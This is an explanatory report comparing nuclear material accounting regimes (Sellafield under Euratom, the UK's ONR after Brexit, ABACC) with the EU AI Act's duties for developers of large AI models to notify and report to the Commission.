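Martiniussen (2004), writing for the environmental group Bellona, describes how the pond, known as B30, deteriorated. It opened around 1960 to hold used fuel from Britain's Magnox reactors, and staff stripped off the fuel's metal cladding there before reprocessing. In 1974 an accident closed the reprocessing plant for a long time, and fuel stayed under water for longer than normal. The cladding corroded, radiation rose and the water clouded, which slowed the stripping and gave the remaining fuel even longer to corrode. A replacement plant took over in 1986.

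BNFL estimated that the pond still held about 1.3 tonnes of plutonium, including about 400 kg in sludge on the floor. That is enough for about 160 bombs at the IAEA's figure of 8 kg each, although someone would first have to remove the fuel and sludge and reprocess them.

According to Greenpeace's *B30 Main Points*, a briefing on the Commission's file, algae grew in the open-air pond, and radiation limited each person to less than an hour's work there a day. The briefing says inspectors had told BNFL after every inspection since 1986 that they could draw no satisfactory conclusion, and that the company had proposed informal plans since the 1980s but carried out none of them. Greenpeace campaigns against Sellafield, but a minister also acknowledged that poor visibility hindered verification, in a parliamentary answer recorded in Hansard (*HC Deb 17 September 2004 vol 424 cc1856-7W*).

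The Commission's published reports revealed little of this. It reported no indication of diversion anywhere in the Community for 1999-2000, and only some discrepancies that it was resolving for 2001. Hansard's *HC Deb 17 July 2003 vol 409 cc515-6W* (2003) records that British ministers quoted both conclusions when an MP asked about the pond. The statements may well have been true, but finding no sign of diversion is weak evidence that none occurred when inspectors cannot see the material. The IAEA did not provide a second check, because Britain was a nuclear-weapon state and the Agency had not chosen B30 for inspection.

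### An order to the government

Under Article 82 of the Euratom treaty, when inspectors report an infringement, the Commission can issue a directive ordering the member state to end it by a set date. This kind of directive applies to one government and one problem, unlike those that set general standards for every member state. If the state misses the date, the Commission or another member state concerned can go straight to the EU's Court of Justice. In an ordinary infringement case, the Commission must first send the state a formal notice and then a reasoned opinion, which can take many months.

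The Commission used this power on 30 March 2004. According to a summary of its press release, *Nuclear safeguards* (2004), it found that BNFL had broken the rules on accounting and inspectors' access. But it required the United Kingdom, not BNFL, to submit an action plan by 1 June. Hopkins, reporting for the environmental news service edie, adds that the plan had to ensure that, within a reasonable time, BNFL accounted for everything in the pond and inspectors could reach it.

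The government sent a plan on 1 June, and the Commission rejected it. According to Hopkins, the competent British authorities had not officially approved the plan. It also lacked details of the safety licences the work would need, the investment projects and the financing. Mahony's *Commission to take UK to court over Sellafield* quotes Loyola de Palacio, the energy commissioner, as saying the plan had "no clear timetable, no detail . . . no money". On 3 September the Commission announced that it would refer the matter to the Court.

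BNFL could not have supplied most of what was missing. It could write an engineering plan but could not license its own work, and as a state-owned company it could hardly promise a large clean-up budget without the government's backing.

### The British reply, and a court case that faded

The government answered that nobody had denied inspectors access. Ministers told Parliament that the Commission had spent about 2,400 inspection days in Britain in 2002, roughly half of them at Sellafield, and that British radiation limits had to protect inspectors like anyone else. They also complained, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 14 September 2004 vol 424 c1535W* (2004), that as of 7 September the government had received no formal or substantive response to its plan, only a press release announcing the court action.

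The complaint about procedure seems fair. The point about access is weaker, because inspectors who visit a pond but cannot see what is in it have not verified its contents, no matter how many days they spend there.

The government's best argument was that safety limited how fast anyone could work. The national nuclear safety inspectorate had already served BNFL with an improvement notice in July 2001 that required it to retrieve and treat 90 percent of the sludge by 2010. An Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2005), the Irish parliament, that Britain's ambassador had later assured Ireland that safety and the environment would come first in the clean-up. If the company had lifted corroded fuel faster to meet the Commission's accounting requirements, it might have exposed its workers to more radiation. According to The Irish Times' *Commission launches legal action over Sellafield*, the Commission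 accepted that the waste was secure and objected only that it could not verify the waste.

Britain was among the governments blocking de Palacio's proposed laws on nuclear safety and waste, and the leader of Ireland's Green Party accused the Commission of using B30 to weaken that resistance. That motive might help explain the timing, but the inspectors' complaints went back to 1986, long before the proposals.

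The Commission had said it would drop the case if talks produced a clear timetable. In January 2006 it told the Irish environment minister that it expected further legal action over the pond. An Irish member of the European Parliament asked in February whether the Commission had carried out its decision to go to court. But in March, according to the Oireachtas (2006), the minister knew of no further action. The infringements section of the European Commission's *Summary of Commission (DG TREN) activities carried out during 2006* (2007) does not mention B30. The case therefore appears to have lapsed without a judgment, and the announcement probably did more to press Britain into talks than to prepare a lawsuit.

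### Thirty kilograms on paper

In February 2005, with the pond dispute unresolved, Britain published its annual nuclear material figures, which showed 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for at Sellafield in the financial year 2003/04. Newspapers reported it as missing plutonium. This issue was separate from the Commission's complaints, though the two are easy to confuse.

This was ordinary material unaccounted for, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority said the figure was within international measurement standards for such plants, according to The Irish Times' *'Missing' Sellafield plutonium is auditing error, says UK*. BNFL said that some years showed a gain and others a loss, and that nobody had stolen anything.

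The critics did not claim to know of a theft either. *Plutonium books don't balance at UK plant* (Ball, 2005) quotes the weapons expert Frank Barnaby, who argued that Sellafield could not prove the plutonium was still on the site. Barnaby estimated that the site reprocessed 30 tonnes of plutonium a year, which would make the gap only 0.1 percent of that amount. His estimate looks too high, but even if the true figure were a tenth of it, the gap would be 1 percent, about the error the industry considered typical.

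Barnaby's point still stands, because normal measurement error at a large reprocessing plant could hide the loss of several bombs' worth of plutonium. But that possibility is not evidence that the operator had broken a rule.

### What the accounts revealed about the THORP leak

Two months later the accounts at Sellafield did reveal a real loss. THORP, the site's newer reprocessing plant, dissolved used fuel in nitric acid and piped the liquid to an accountancy tank, where staff weighed it and measured its uranium and plutonium. The pipe broke just above the tank. About 83,000 litres of liquid, containing some 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, ran onto the floor of a sealed, heavily shielded cell.

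The accounting equipment contributed to the pipe's failure. Livens and Bodel explain in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the tank hung freely so that staff could weigh it. In 1997, a change in how the plant operated the tank removed a restraint on its movement, and the swaying gradually wore out the pipe.

The leak began before 28 August 2004. The plant's safety case, the operator's formal argument that it was safe, assumed that staff would detect such a leak within days. According to *Culture clubbed* in Nuclear Engineering International, the safety regulator's investigation found that the liquid-level gauge had not been working properly and that staff had grown used to ignoring alarms. Samples from the cell's drains in August, November and February contained uranium, but nobody acted on them.

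On 18 April 2005 staff noticed that the uranium and plutonium figures did not agree, an Irish minister told the Oireachtas (2005). They sent in cameras, found the leak and shut down the process on 21 April. The accounts had revealed a leak that the alarms had missed, even though the accounts were meant to detect diversion rather than monitor the plant.

However, Livens and Bodel write that the figures can take more than a month to produce after the end of a campaign (a run of fuel through the plant). The leak's location also made detection harder. The liquid escaped before it reached the tank, so staff had never weighed it. They could notice the loss only by comparing what arrived in the tank with what the fuel should have contained. Used fuel is too radioactive for staff to measure its plutonium directly, so the expected figure comes from the reactor operators' estimates.

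The early leakage may also have been too small to distinguish from measurement error. The pipe probably broke completely only in January 2005, when the leak became faster, according to World Nuclear News' *Thorp report calls for sustained excellence*. If so, about three months passed before the accounts revealed the worst of the leak. Staff could then see from the accounts that material was missing from the process, but not where it was. A camera showed that the plutonium had never left the building.

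The leak was also unrelated to the 29.6 kg. That figure covered the year to March 2004, and the company concluded from its own investigation that the pipe was first damaged around August 2004. The company recovered the spilt liquid, but the 29.6 kg may never have existed.

### The warning of 15 February 2006

Ten months after the leak was discovered, the Commission used Article 83 to issue British Nuclear Group Sellafield a warning, the mildest sanction. It found that the company had broken the treaty's articles on record-keeping and inspection, the safeguards regulation, and the particular safeguard provisions for its plants (European Commission, *Decision 2006/626*, published summary, 2006).

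According to Crosbie's *Sellafield told its accounting 'not good'*, a Commission spokesman said that inspectors had not been able to do their work properly, that the company had changed technical characteristics without telling the Commission, and that the accounts were not up to date. The Commission therefore could not be sure what was happening to the material at any given time.

The decision covered accounting and reporting across the site, including THORP. The Commission expressly did not find that material had been "actually lost or diverted from its intended purpose". This is weaker than finding that everything was in place, but the Commission concluded in its review of 2006 that nobody had diverted material in the member states.

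The company had four months to put remedies in place and report on them, and then six months to show that they worked. If it failed, the Commission could take further legal action. The British government received a copy of the decision but no instructions.

Accounts differ on how far the leak caused the warning. The Irish environment minister believed that the two were linked. The Commission had told the minister two weeks earlier that it "had been misled" over THORP, without explaining how. But the Commission's spokesman said that the warning did not concern safety, and he listed breaches that extended well beyond the broken pipe.

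Britain dealt with the safety failures separately. The national regulator prosecuted the company for breaking its site licence conditions, and the company pleaded guilty to three offences. In October 2006 a British court fined it £500,000, a penalty the Commission could not have imposed.

### Why the Commission repealed the warning

The company first said it could not comment in detail because it had not yet received the decision, and that it was working closely with the inspectors. In late April it went to court. Its arguments appear in the Official Journal of the European Union (2006). It claimed that the Commission had no power to impose accounting quality standards beyond the existing rules, and that the measures intruded on the work of national authorities. It also argued that the Commission was really acting on safety concerns, had never given the company a proper hearing, and had imposed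 a disproportionate sanction.

The claim about safety looks weak, because a plant that loses track of 160 kg of plutonium for months has an accounting problem, even if it has other problems too. The claim about quality standards was more serious, because the Commission had demanded continuous improvement of the whole accounting system, and that duty is harder to find in the rules than a duty to file a correct report.

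No court decided these points. The company's appeal automatically suspended the warning, as an earlier appeal had suspended the sanction against ANF Lingen. The first deadline was to run from the decision's publication, but the Commission did not publish it until 19 September, almost five months after the appeal. By then the warning was suspended, so the deadlines had no legal force when they should have started.

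The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 3 sierpnia 2009 r* (2010), the published summary of the repeal, describes how the dispute ended. The two sides agreed to pause the lawsuit and look for a solution outside court. They met regularly and agreed on a programme of specific corrections, which the company supported with a wider plan to improve safeguards across the site. Commission staff then reviewed the company's final report and checked the results at Sellafield. They concluded that the company had taken the necessary steps, and the Commission repealed the warning on 3 August 2009.

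The Commission repealed the warning because the company had done the work, without conceding that the warning had been wrong, and planned to keep checking through ordinary inspections. The company escaped a standing sanction without having to win in court. The arrangement was sensible, but the outcome took almost three and a half years, while the original deadlines would have required it in ten months.

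### What the company could not do alone

The company could correct its accounts itself. It had to change its procedures and satisfy the inspectors. The Commission could negotiate all of this with the company, while the government only received copies.

The pond was different because the unmeasured material lay under several metres of clouded water. To produce a reliable figure, somebody had to retrieve, treat and measure the fuel and sludge. That required licences from the national safety inspectorate and years of spending. In a state aid decision of April 2006, the European Commission described how assets had passed from BNFL to a public body, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority. The Authority's income would very probably not cover the cost of the clean-up, so the state would pay the rest.

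According to Greenpeace's summary of its file on B30, the Commission threatened to impose sanctions on BNFL if Britain delayed further, but these would have achieved little. A warning would have repeated what BNFL had heard after every inspection since 1986. Administrators could have given orders inside the plant, but they could not have issued a licence or raised money from the Treasury. The most severe sanction was to take the material away, which nobody had yet managed to do.

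The state's involvement was partly particular to Sellafield. A rich private owner could have paid for the work itself, and the Commission might then have dealt mainly with the company. The national inspectorate would still have had to license the work, because the Euratom Treaty let the Commission demand an accurate account of the fuel but gave it no authority over how to remove the fuel safely.

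## The United Kingdom after Euratom: the same operators reporting to a national regulator

At 11 pm on 31 December 2020, Sellafield and the rest of Britain's civil nuclear industry stopped reporting to the European Commission. They now file their declarations and accounts with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the national regulator that already oversaw their safety and security. ONR then reports to the IAEA. Because the plants and their uranium did not change, Britain is the closest thing to a before-and-after test of reporting to a supranational body versus a national regulator.

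The United Kingdom left Euratom because the government held that leaving the EU meant leaving Euratom too, not because of a dispute over safeguards. The government promised a national system as effective and as broad as Euratom's, which is more than the IAEA asks for. In effect, it planned to change little except who received the reports.

### What Britain had to replace

Britain gave formal notice on 29 March 2017, so it had less than four years to build a replacement. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy (BEIS) led the work, and its *Explanatory Memorandum to the Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* (2019) lists the legal arrangements that had to end: the 2005 Commission regulation, the Commission's individual decisions for British plants, and the three-way agreement between Britain, Euratom and the IAEA. Britain also needed its own inspectors, database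 and trade agreements.

| Under Euratom | British replacement | Key dates |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty powers over operators | Nuclear Safeguards Act | Became law 26 June 2018 |
| Three-way agreement with the IAEA | Two-party agreement and additional protocol | Signed 7 June 2018 |
| 2005 Commission regulation | Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 | Made 7 February 2019 |
| Euratom's agreements with the United States, Canada and Australia | A separate agreement with each | Last foreign approval 27 February 2019 |
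| The Commission's accounting database | ONR's own database | Contract 25 May 2018; testing complete March 2019 |
| The Commission's inspectors | An ONR team of about 30 to 35, including accountants | 13 officers recruited by March 2018 |

The trade agreements were urgent because some supplier countries sell nuclear goods only under an agreement that includes safeguards. BEIS expected that, without safeguards, British power stations would use up their fuel stocks and then close. As in the 1950s, foreign suppliers' requirements were a strong reason to keep standards high. A 1998 agreement with Japan stayed in force, but the two countries had to exchange notes on how it would work outside Euratom. They were still negotiating a permanent amendment in November 2019, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 5th November 2019* (2019).

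Recruiting inspectors was slower than signing treaties. The Institute for Government, a think tank, estimated before the exit that ONR needed 20 more inspectors and that each took five years to train. By March 2018 ONR had recruited just over half the safeguards officers it needed, according to the trade magazine Utility Week. Britain's transition period with the EU helped a great deal, because Euratom's inspectors kept working in Britain until the end of 2020 and ONR's recruits could shadow them.

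ONR also had time to test its database. BEIS's *Report to Parliament on the Government's Progress on the UK's Exit* (2019) describes a three-month trial in which ONR processed accounts for the IAEA in parallel with the existing system. The trial ended in March 2019, 21 months before anyone had to depend on the database.

### The price of leaving a shared inspectorate

BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), the government's final cost forecast, put ONR's transition costs at about £28 million up to December 2020. After that, ONR would spend about £9.5 million a year on work that cost Euratom about £8.1 million. But Britain had been paying only about £4 million a year towards Euratom's safeguards, because its sites took up around 26 percent of Euratom's inspection days while it contributed around 13 percent of the EU budget.

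The UK's yearly safeguards bill would rise by about £5.5 million, mostly because the country would lose a subsidy from other Euratom members. Only £1.4 million of the increase would come from a small inspectorate being more expensive than a large one. Any country with few nuclear plants would lose economies of scale by leaving, but one that pays more into Euratom than it gets back in inspections could still save money.

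Even the £1.4 million figure is uncertain. In BEIS's draft from four months earlier, also titled *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* (2018), officials expected ONR to do the job for slightly less than Euratom because ONR could share offices and overheads with its safety work. They also estimated that the transition would cost £12 million, less than half the later figure, because they left out some of the costs of the transition period.

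General taxation funded Euratom's inspections, and the British government paid for ONR's at first, but since April 2022 operators have paid most of the cost through fees. BEIS's *The Draft Nuclear Safeguards Fees Regulations 20XX* (2020) forecast a total of £123 million over ten years, including inflation and a 20 percent allowance for optimism bias. Sellafield would account for £59 million. The government owns Sellafield and two other operators, so about £74 million of the total would move from one public body to another.

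BEIS noticed that fees might discourage a new holder of nuclear material from coming forward. This risk applies to any system that starts with a declaration, whether the inspectorate is national or supranational. An international body that charged companies for each report could discourage them in the same way.

### The same reports, one new duty

British operators' routine hardly changed after the UK left Euratom. Under *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019*, they send the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) the same monthly and yearly reports they used to send to Euratom in Luxembourg, with the same 15-day deadline for the monthly ones. They also continued to describe their plants on Euratom's questionnaire.

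The main addition was a compulsory accountancy and control plan, in which the operator sets out how it measures, records and controls its material. The Commission had recommended such plans in 2009 but had not required them. According to BEIS's *Nuclear Safeguards Regulations Consultation* (2018), operators mostly saw the value of a single document but warned that large sites would need time to write one, so the government delayed the requirement until January 2021. BEIS wanted operators to take responsibility for safeguards rather than just submit to inspections.

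Enforcement changed more than reporting did. The Commission cannot even fine an operator, whereas a British operator that fails to send its monthly report commits a criminal offence. ONR says it starts with advice and prosecutes only in the most serious cases. It can therefore fit its response to how badly a careless company is at fault more closely than the Commission could with ANF Lingen.

The drafters kept the particular safeguard provisions but forgot to make it an offence to break them. The omission probably did no harm in the early years, since ONR had not issued any such provisions by 2023, and Parliament corrected it in 2026.

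### What operators told the review

The 2019 regulations required a review before 2024. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ), which had taken over BEIS's energy work, published its *Post Implementation Review 2019 Nuclear Safeguards Regulations* in 2023. DESNZ chose a "light touch" method because the rules were less than three years old. Officials held one workshop for industry, met ONR and some operators separately, sent a short questionnaire, and read the annual reports of ONR and the IAEA.

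Asked how successfully the new system had matched Euratom's coverage and effectiveness, 55 percent of respondents answered "moderately successful" and 33 percent "very successful". For keeping the confidence of the public, industry and trading partners, 66 percent rated it "very successful". These percentages are all ninths, rounded down, so there were probably only nine respondents. The questionnaire also went to ONR, so one of the nine may have been the regulator assessing its own work. DESNZ's conclusion that the rules had been "broadly successful" is believable but rests on very few opinions.

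The complaints are more informative, because operators had little reason to invent them. A third of respondents thought the rules were only slightly successful in following good regulatory practice, mainly because of the accountancy and control plans. Operators said the plans took a lot of work, and that ONR wanted more detail than they had expected and made inconsistent and disproportionate demands. ONR had admitted in an earlier review that some newer inspectors treated its guidance as a checklist. This problem is predictable when an agency recruits quickly and asks new inspectors to exercise judgment.

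The plans also seem to have cost more than forecast. In 2018 BEIS forecast that the new system would cost businesses about £1.3 million in total over ten years. Most of the respondents who gave a figure in 2023 put their costs at between £400,000 and £900,000 in two and a half years. Two operators in the middle of that range would have spent the full ten-year amount between them. Some respondents may have included ONR's fees, which the forecast left out, so the overrun is hard to measure. None of them named an economic benefit.

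Operators also wanted more flexibility. The law itself contained the reporting forms, so ONR could not update one to follow the IAEA without new legislation. DESNZ made six recommendations:

- remove provisions that were redundant or duplicated others, and take the forms out of the law;
- clarify what an accountancy and control plan is for;
- set out a process for plants that undergo major changes;
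- let ONR revoke particular safeguard provisions;
- tidy up the rules on records, special reports and notice periods;
- amend related legislation to match.

The proposals included dropping ONR's separate annual report on safeguards, on the grounds that its general reports cover the subject. This would save some work, but the separate report is the fullest public account of how the system performs.

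### Making time for the regulator

Britain must tell the IAEA about certain changes to a plant's design within 30 days, and the 2019 regulations gave operators the same 30 days to tell ONR. A minister told the House of Lords, in a debate reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit and Fees) (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), that an operator could therefore submit its declaration on the last day. ONR would then have to check it and send it to the IAEA that same day.

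The government first proposed cutting the operators' time to 15 days, but they objected that they needed longer to get documents approved internally. The final rule gives them 23 days and ONR seven. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019 and the Nuclear Safeguards (Fees) Regulations* (2026), the official response to a consultation with 13 respondents, describes similar compromises on trade. Operators must now give notice 13 days before they pack an export, instead of seven, and seven days before they unpack an import, instead of four.

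Any intermediary takes time to handle reports, so this delay is not specific to reporting through a state. The Commission also needs time to check what it forwards, and its notice periods for exports and imports are roughly as long as the new British ones.

The amended rules took effect in July 2026, according to ONR's *New guidance helps operators meet updated nuclear safeguards duties* (2026). They replace Euratom's design questionnaire with the IAEA's. Existing plants will use the old form for one more year and then switch to the new one, and every plant must have switched within three years. The Euratom form will have outlasted Britain's membership by more than six years. The government conceded that it could have told operators about the switch earlier. Operators must also now keep their accounting records for 30 years instead of five.

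### What ONR found in 2025

ONR's *Safeguards Annual Report 2025* covers 67 material balance areas and more than 130 small holders, such as universities. Over the year ONR sent the IAEA more than a thousand accounting reports, containing about 500,000 lines of data. It met the deadlines, and the IAEA told ONR it was meeting Britain's obligations effectively.

| ONR's checks in 2025 | Number | No formal action | Improvement sought |
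|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On-site inspections | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Assessments of design declarations | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Assessments of accountancy and control plans | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Assessments of small holders | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Both accountancy and control plans that ONR assessed fell short, five years after the duty began. Two plans are a tiny sample, but the result fits the complaints in the 2023 review. Operators are managing the duties they brought from Euratom but having trouble with the one Britain added.

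The accounting figures that ONR sends to Vienna also sometimes differ from the records that IAEA inspectors see at British sites. ONR attributes this to differences between the domestic reporting rules and the agreement with the IAEA, which distort the figures when it converts them from one format to the other. The explanation is innocent, but harmless mismatches make a real discrepancy a little harder to spot. The new questionnaire will not solve this, because it covers plant design rather than accounts.

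Euratom made about 320 inspections in Britain in 2014, if Britain's share of its 1,234 inspections was 26 percent, as it was for inspection days. In 2025 ONR made 20 and the IAEA made 31. These counts are not strictly comparable, since one ONR inspection may involve more people and more days, and both of Sellafield's reprocessing plants have closed since 2014. But BEIS assumed in 2018 that inspections would continue at Euratom's level, and the closures and differences in counting seem unlikely to explain a gap this large.

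ONR has probably replaced many visits with desk work. It assessed every accounting report that operators submitted, and its broader inspections test whole systems, such as how a site measures or tracks its material. That may be a sensible use of a small staff. But when the IAEA cuts routine visits elsewhere, it can still rely on wide access, whereas in Britain it visits very few places.

### A volunteer with a long apprenticeship

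The IAEA carried out 31 inspections in Britain in 2025, all at four facilities on two sites. As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain accepts these inspections voluntarily, and it can withdraw material from safeguards. Euratom regularly inspected the other plants before 2021, but no international inspectorate now routinely visits most of them.

The United Kingdom gave up more independent checking by leaving Euratom than a typical member would. A country like Belgium would still have to accept IAEA inspection of all its civil plants after leaving.

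The British case understates the cost and difficulty for a state that would have to create operator reporting from scratch. British operators had been keeping nuclear material accounts for Euratom since the 1970s. They had trained staff, working measurement systems and decades of records, and ONR already knew the sites as their safety regulator. Even so, changing who received the existing reports took nearly four years and about £28 million.

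### ABACC, a regional inspectorate that governments file with

Argentina and Brazil set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991, after years of suspicion about each other's nuclear programmes. Like Euratom, it keeps its own accounts, carries out its own inspections and has a joint agreement with the IAEA. However, operators report to their national authority, which passes the reports to ABACC, which sends them on to the IAEA. ABACC gets its independence from borrowing inspectors from the two national authorities and sending them to inspect the other country's plants. This works well for two neighbours who mainly want to reassure each other, and it avoids creating a supranational body with power over companies. A regional inspectorate can evidently do without direct reporting if inspectors from the rival country check the figures.

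### Independence and uniformity

ONR makes its daily decisions independently of ministers, but Parliament can change its powers, and the state owns Sellafield, the largest operator it regulates for safeguards. If Sellafield's nuclear material accounts were inadequate because the government would not fund the work, ONR could prosecute the company, but it could not order the government to act and threaten to take it to court, as the Commission did in 2004. Euratom member states can no longer bring such a case against the UK either.

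At a site like Sellafield, ONR has the advantage over the Commission of regulating safety, security and safeguards together, and its inspectors made several joint visits in 2025. It can settle conflicts between these aims internally, although outsiders will find it harder to see which aim it compromised.

The loss of uniformity mainly affects shipments across the border. Before 2021 the Commission could match a Dutch company's shipment with a British plant's receipt. Now the Dutch company reports to the Commission in Luxembourg and the British plant reports to ONR. The two figures can be compared only at the IAEA, or through the reports that Britain and Euratom exchange under their cooperation agreement. With only one country having left, this is a nuisance. If all of Euratom's members reported nationally, every shipment between them would have to be matched this way.

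In return, Britain can change its rules without asking other governments. It has used this freedom to exempt schools with tiny samples of uranium and to make the accountancy plans compulsory. Reform has not been noticeably faster, since the British changes took about two and a half years from the published review to the new law, and the Commission's took about three.

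## AI developers already reporting to the European Commission under the AI Act

Since 2 August 2025, companies that develop the largest AI models have had to notify the European Commission directly, much as nuclear operators do. The duty comes from the AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation that, like Euratom's regulations, binds companies without any national law. The Commission's AI Office, which works separately from the safeguards inspectors in Luxembourg, handles the notices.

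The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which mainly gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk uses of AI. It did not change the articles that require developers to notify the Commission of large models, or those on the information requests and fines that support this requirement. The law firm Steptoe also reads the amendments as neither suspending nor delaying these duties.

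### Which models a company must notify

The duties apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into other products. A company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its "provider" under the Act. According to the European Commission, a model counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm such as cyberattacks, loss of human control or help with biological weapons. In explanatory answers, the Commission said that training a model above this threshold cost tens of millions and that only a handful of companies were developing such models.

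A company can work out in advance whether a model will cross the line. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token (a short piece of text) in the training data. For an invented model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (10 × 10¹²) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the company uses 10,000 chips that each complete 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the run takes about 35 days and passes 10²⁵ FLOP on day 29.

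*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets the deadline for the notice. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition, or after "it becomes known that it will be met". A company that settles its training plan on 1 March and starts the run on 1 April should therefore notify by the middle of March, before training begins. According to a recital to the Act, providers can know this early because they have to reserve the computing power beforehand.

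In practice, the rule leaves some room for delay. Because plans change, a company could say it was not sure of the run's final size until day 29. The Commission would need internal planning documents to disprove this.

The threshold is also a rough guide to danger, because more efficient training methods let a company make a more capable model with less computation. The Commission is reviewing the threshold and can change it through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Euratom's effective kilogram is a rule of thumb too, but the physics behind it doesn't change.

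### Arguing that a model is harmless

When a provider notifies the Commission that a model has crossed the threshold, it can also argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. It must base its arguments on the model's specific characteristics. For instance, a company might argue that it used the computation to train on a narrow kind of data and that the model is weak at everything else. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, it rejects them and the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

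The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It bases the decision on criteria listed in an annex. The provider can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after the designation, and must give new reasons. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

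If the Commission learns of a large model that nobody has notified, it can designate that one as well. Unlike a uranium shipment, a training run has no second party that must report it, so the AI Office relies on public information, complaints and insiders. The Commission has set up a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

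### What a developer sends after the notice

The notice only has to contain enough information to show that the model meets the condition. Most of the detail is in technical documentation, which providers must write and keep up to date for every general-purpose model except some open-source ones. This documentation covers how the provider trained and tested the model, and the AI Office sees it only on request.

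Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties in general terms, and a voluntary Code of Practice, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), gives the details. Companies that do not sign the code, such as Meta, which declined in July 2025, must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

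A signatory must write a Safety and Security Framework that sets out how it will assess and limit systemic risks. It must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. If the company in the example notifies on 15 March, it must confirm its framework by 12 April and submit it within about a week, while the model is still in training.

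Before release, the company also submits a Model Report on how the model behaves, what risks the company found, what it did about any problems and what outside evaluators concluded. After release, the company reviews its framework at least once a year and updates its reports as risks change. It must report serious incidents quickly, for example within two days if one affects critical infrastructure.

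These reports give the AI Office much more information about danger than a FLOP count does. But the company defines the risk levels in its framework and decides which are acceptable. As with Euratom's "conformity-control", the AI Office is partly checking a company against the company's own declaration, so it has little to check if the framework is vague.

The Code has less legal weight than it might have had, because the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU through a formal legal act. The Commission now only publishes its assessment of whether a code is adequate. A provider can still rely on an adequate code to demonstrate compliance, but signing one does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

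### Powers that began in August 2026

The AI Office had to wait a year to enforce the duties. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

The AI Office can start by asking a provider for documents and information. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

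The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, ignores a request, gives misleading information or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million could in principle be fined more than it takes in over a year.

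The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for evaluations. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produced), its source code and the computers that host it. This access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. This is sensible because a company that saw the test questions could train its model to pass them.

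In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. Otherwise the provider has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, in no more than 50 pages. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, so the Act also gives the Commission a contact inside the EU. A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a model on the market, according to Taylor Wessing, another law firm. The representative checks that the provider has met its obligations, keeps copies of the documentation and deals with the AI Office.

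A foreign AI developer's representative in the EU may be a law firm that has never visited the data centre, whereas a foreign-owned nuclear plant has local managers who answer for it. The representative can pass on a request, but it cannot measure anything or change how the company trains its models. The Commission's leverage over the developer therefore comes from the threat of fines and of losing European customers.

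### The record so far

Little official information is available about how well developers have complied with the notification duty. The European Commission's August 2026 announcement does not say how many notices it has received or which models they covered. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the announcement does not mention such a list. In September the Commission would not say which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026).

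Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates those requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the enforcement powers began. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about evaluations, incidents and security. Mätzler's firm acts as a representative for AI developers, so he saw the process from the companies' side. He describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

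The Commission sent the requests to dozens of companies, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number at more than thirty and says that some requests concerned copyright rather than safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, discussed the requests with Euractiv but did not name the recipients (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

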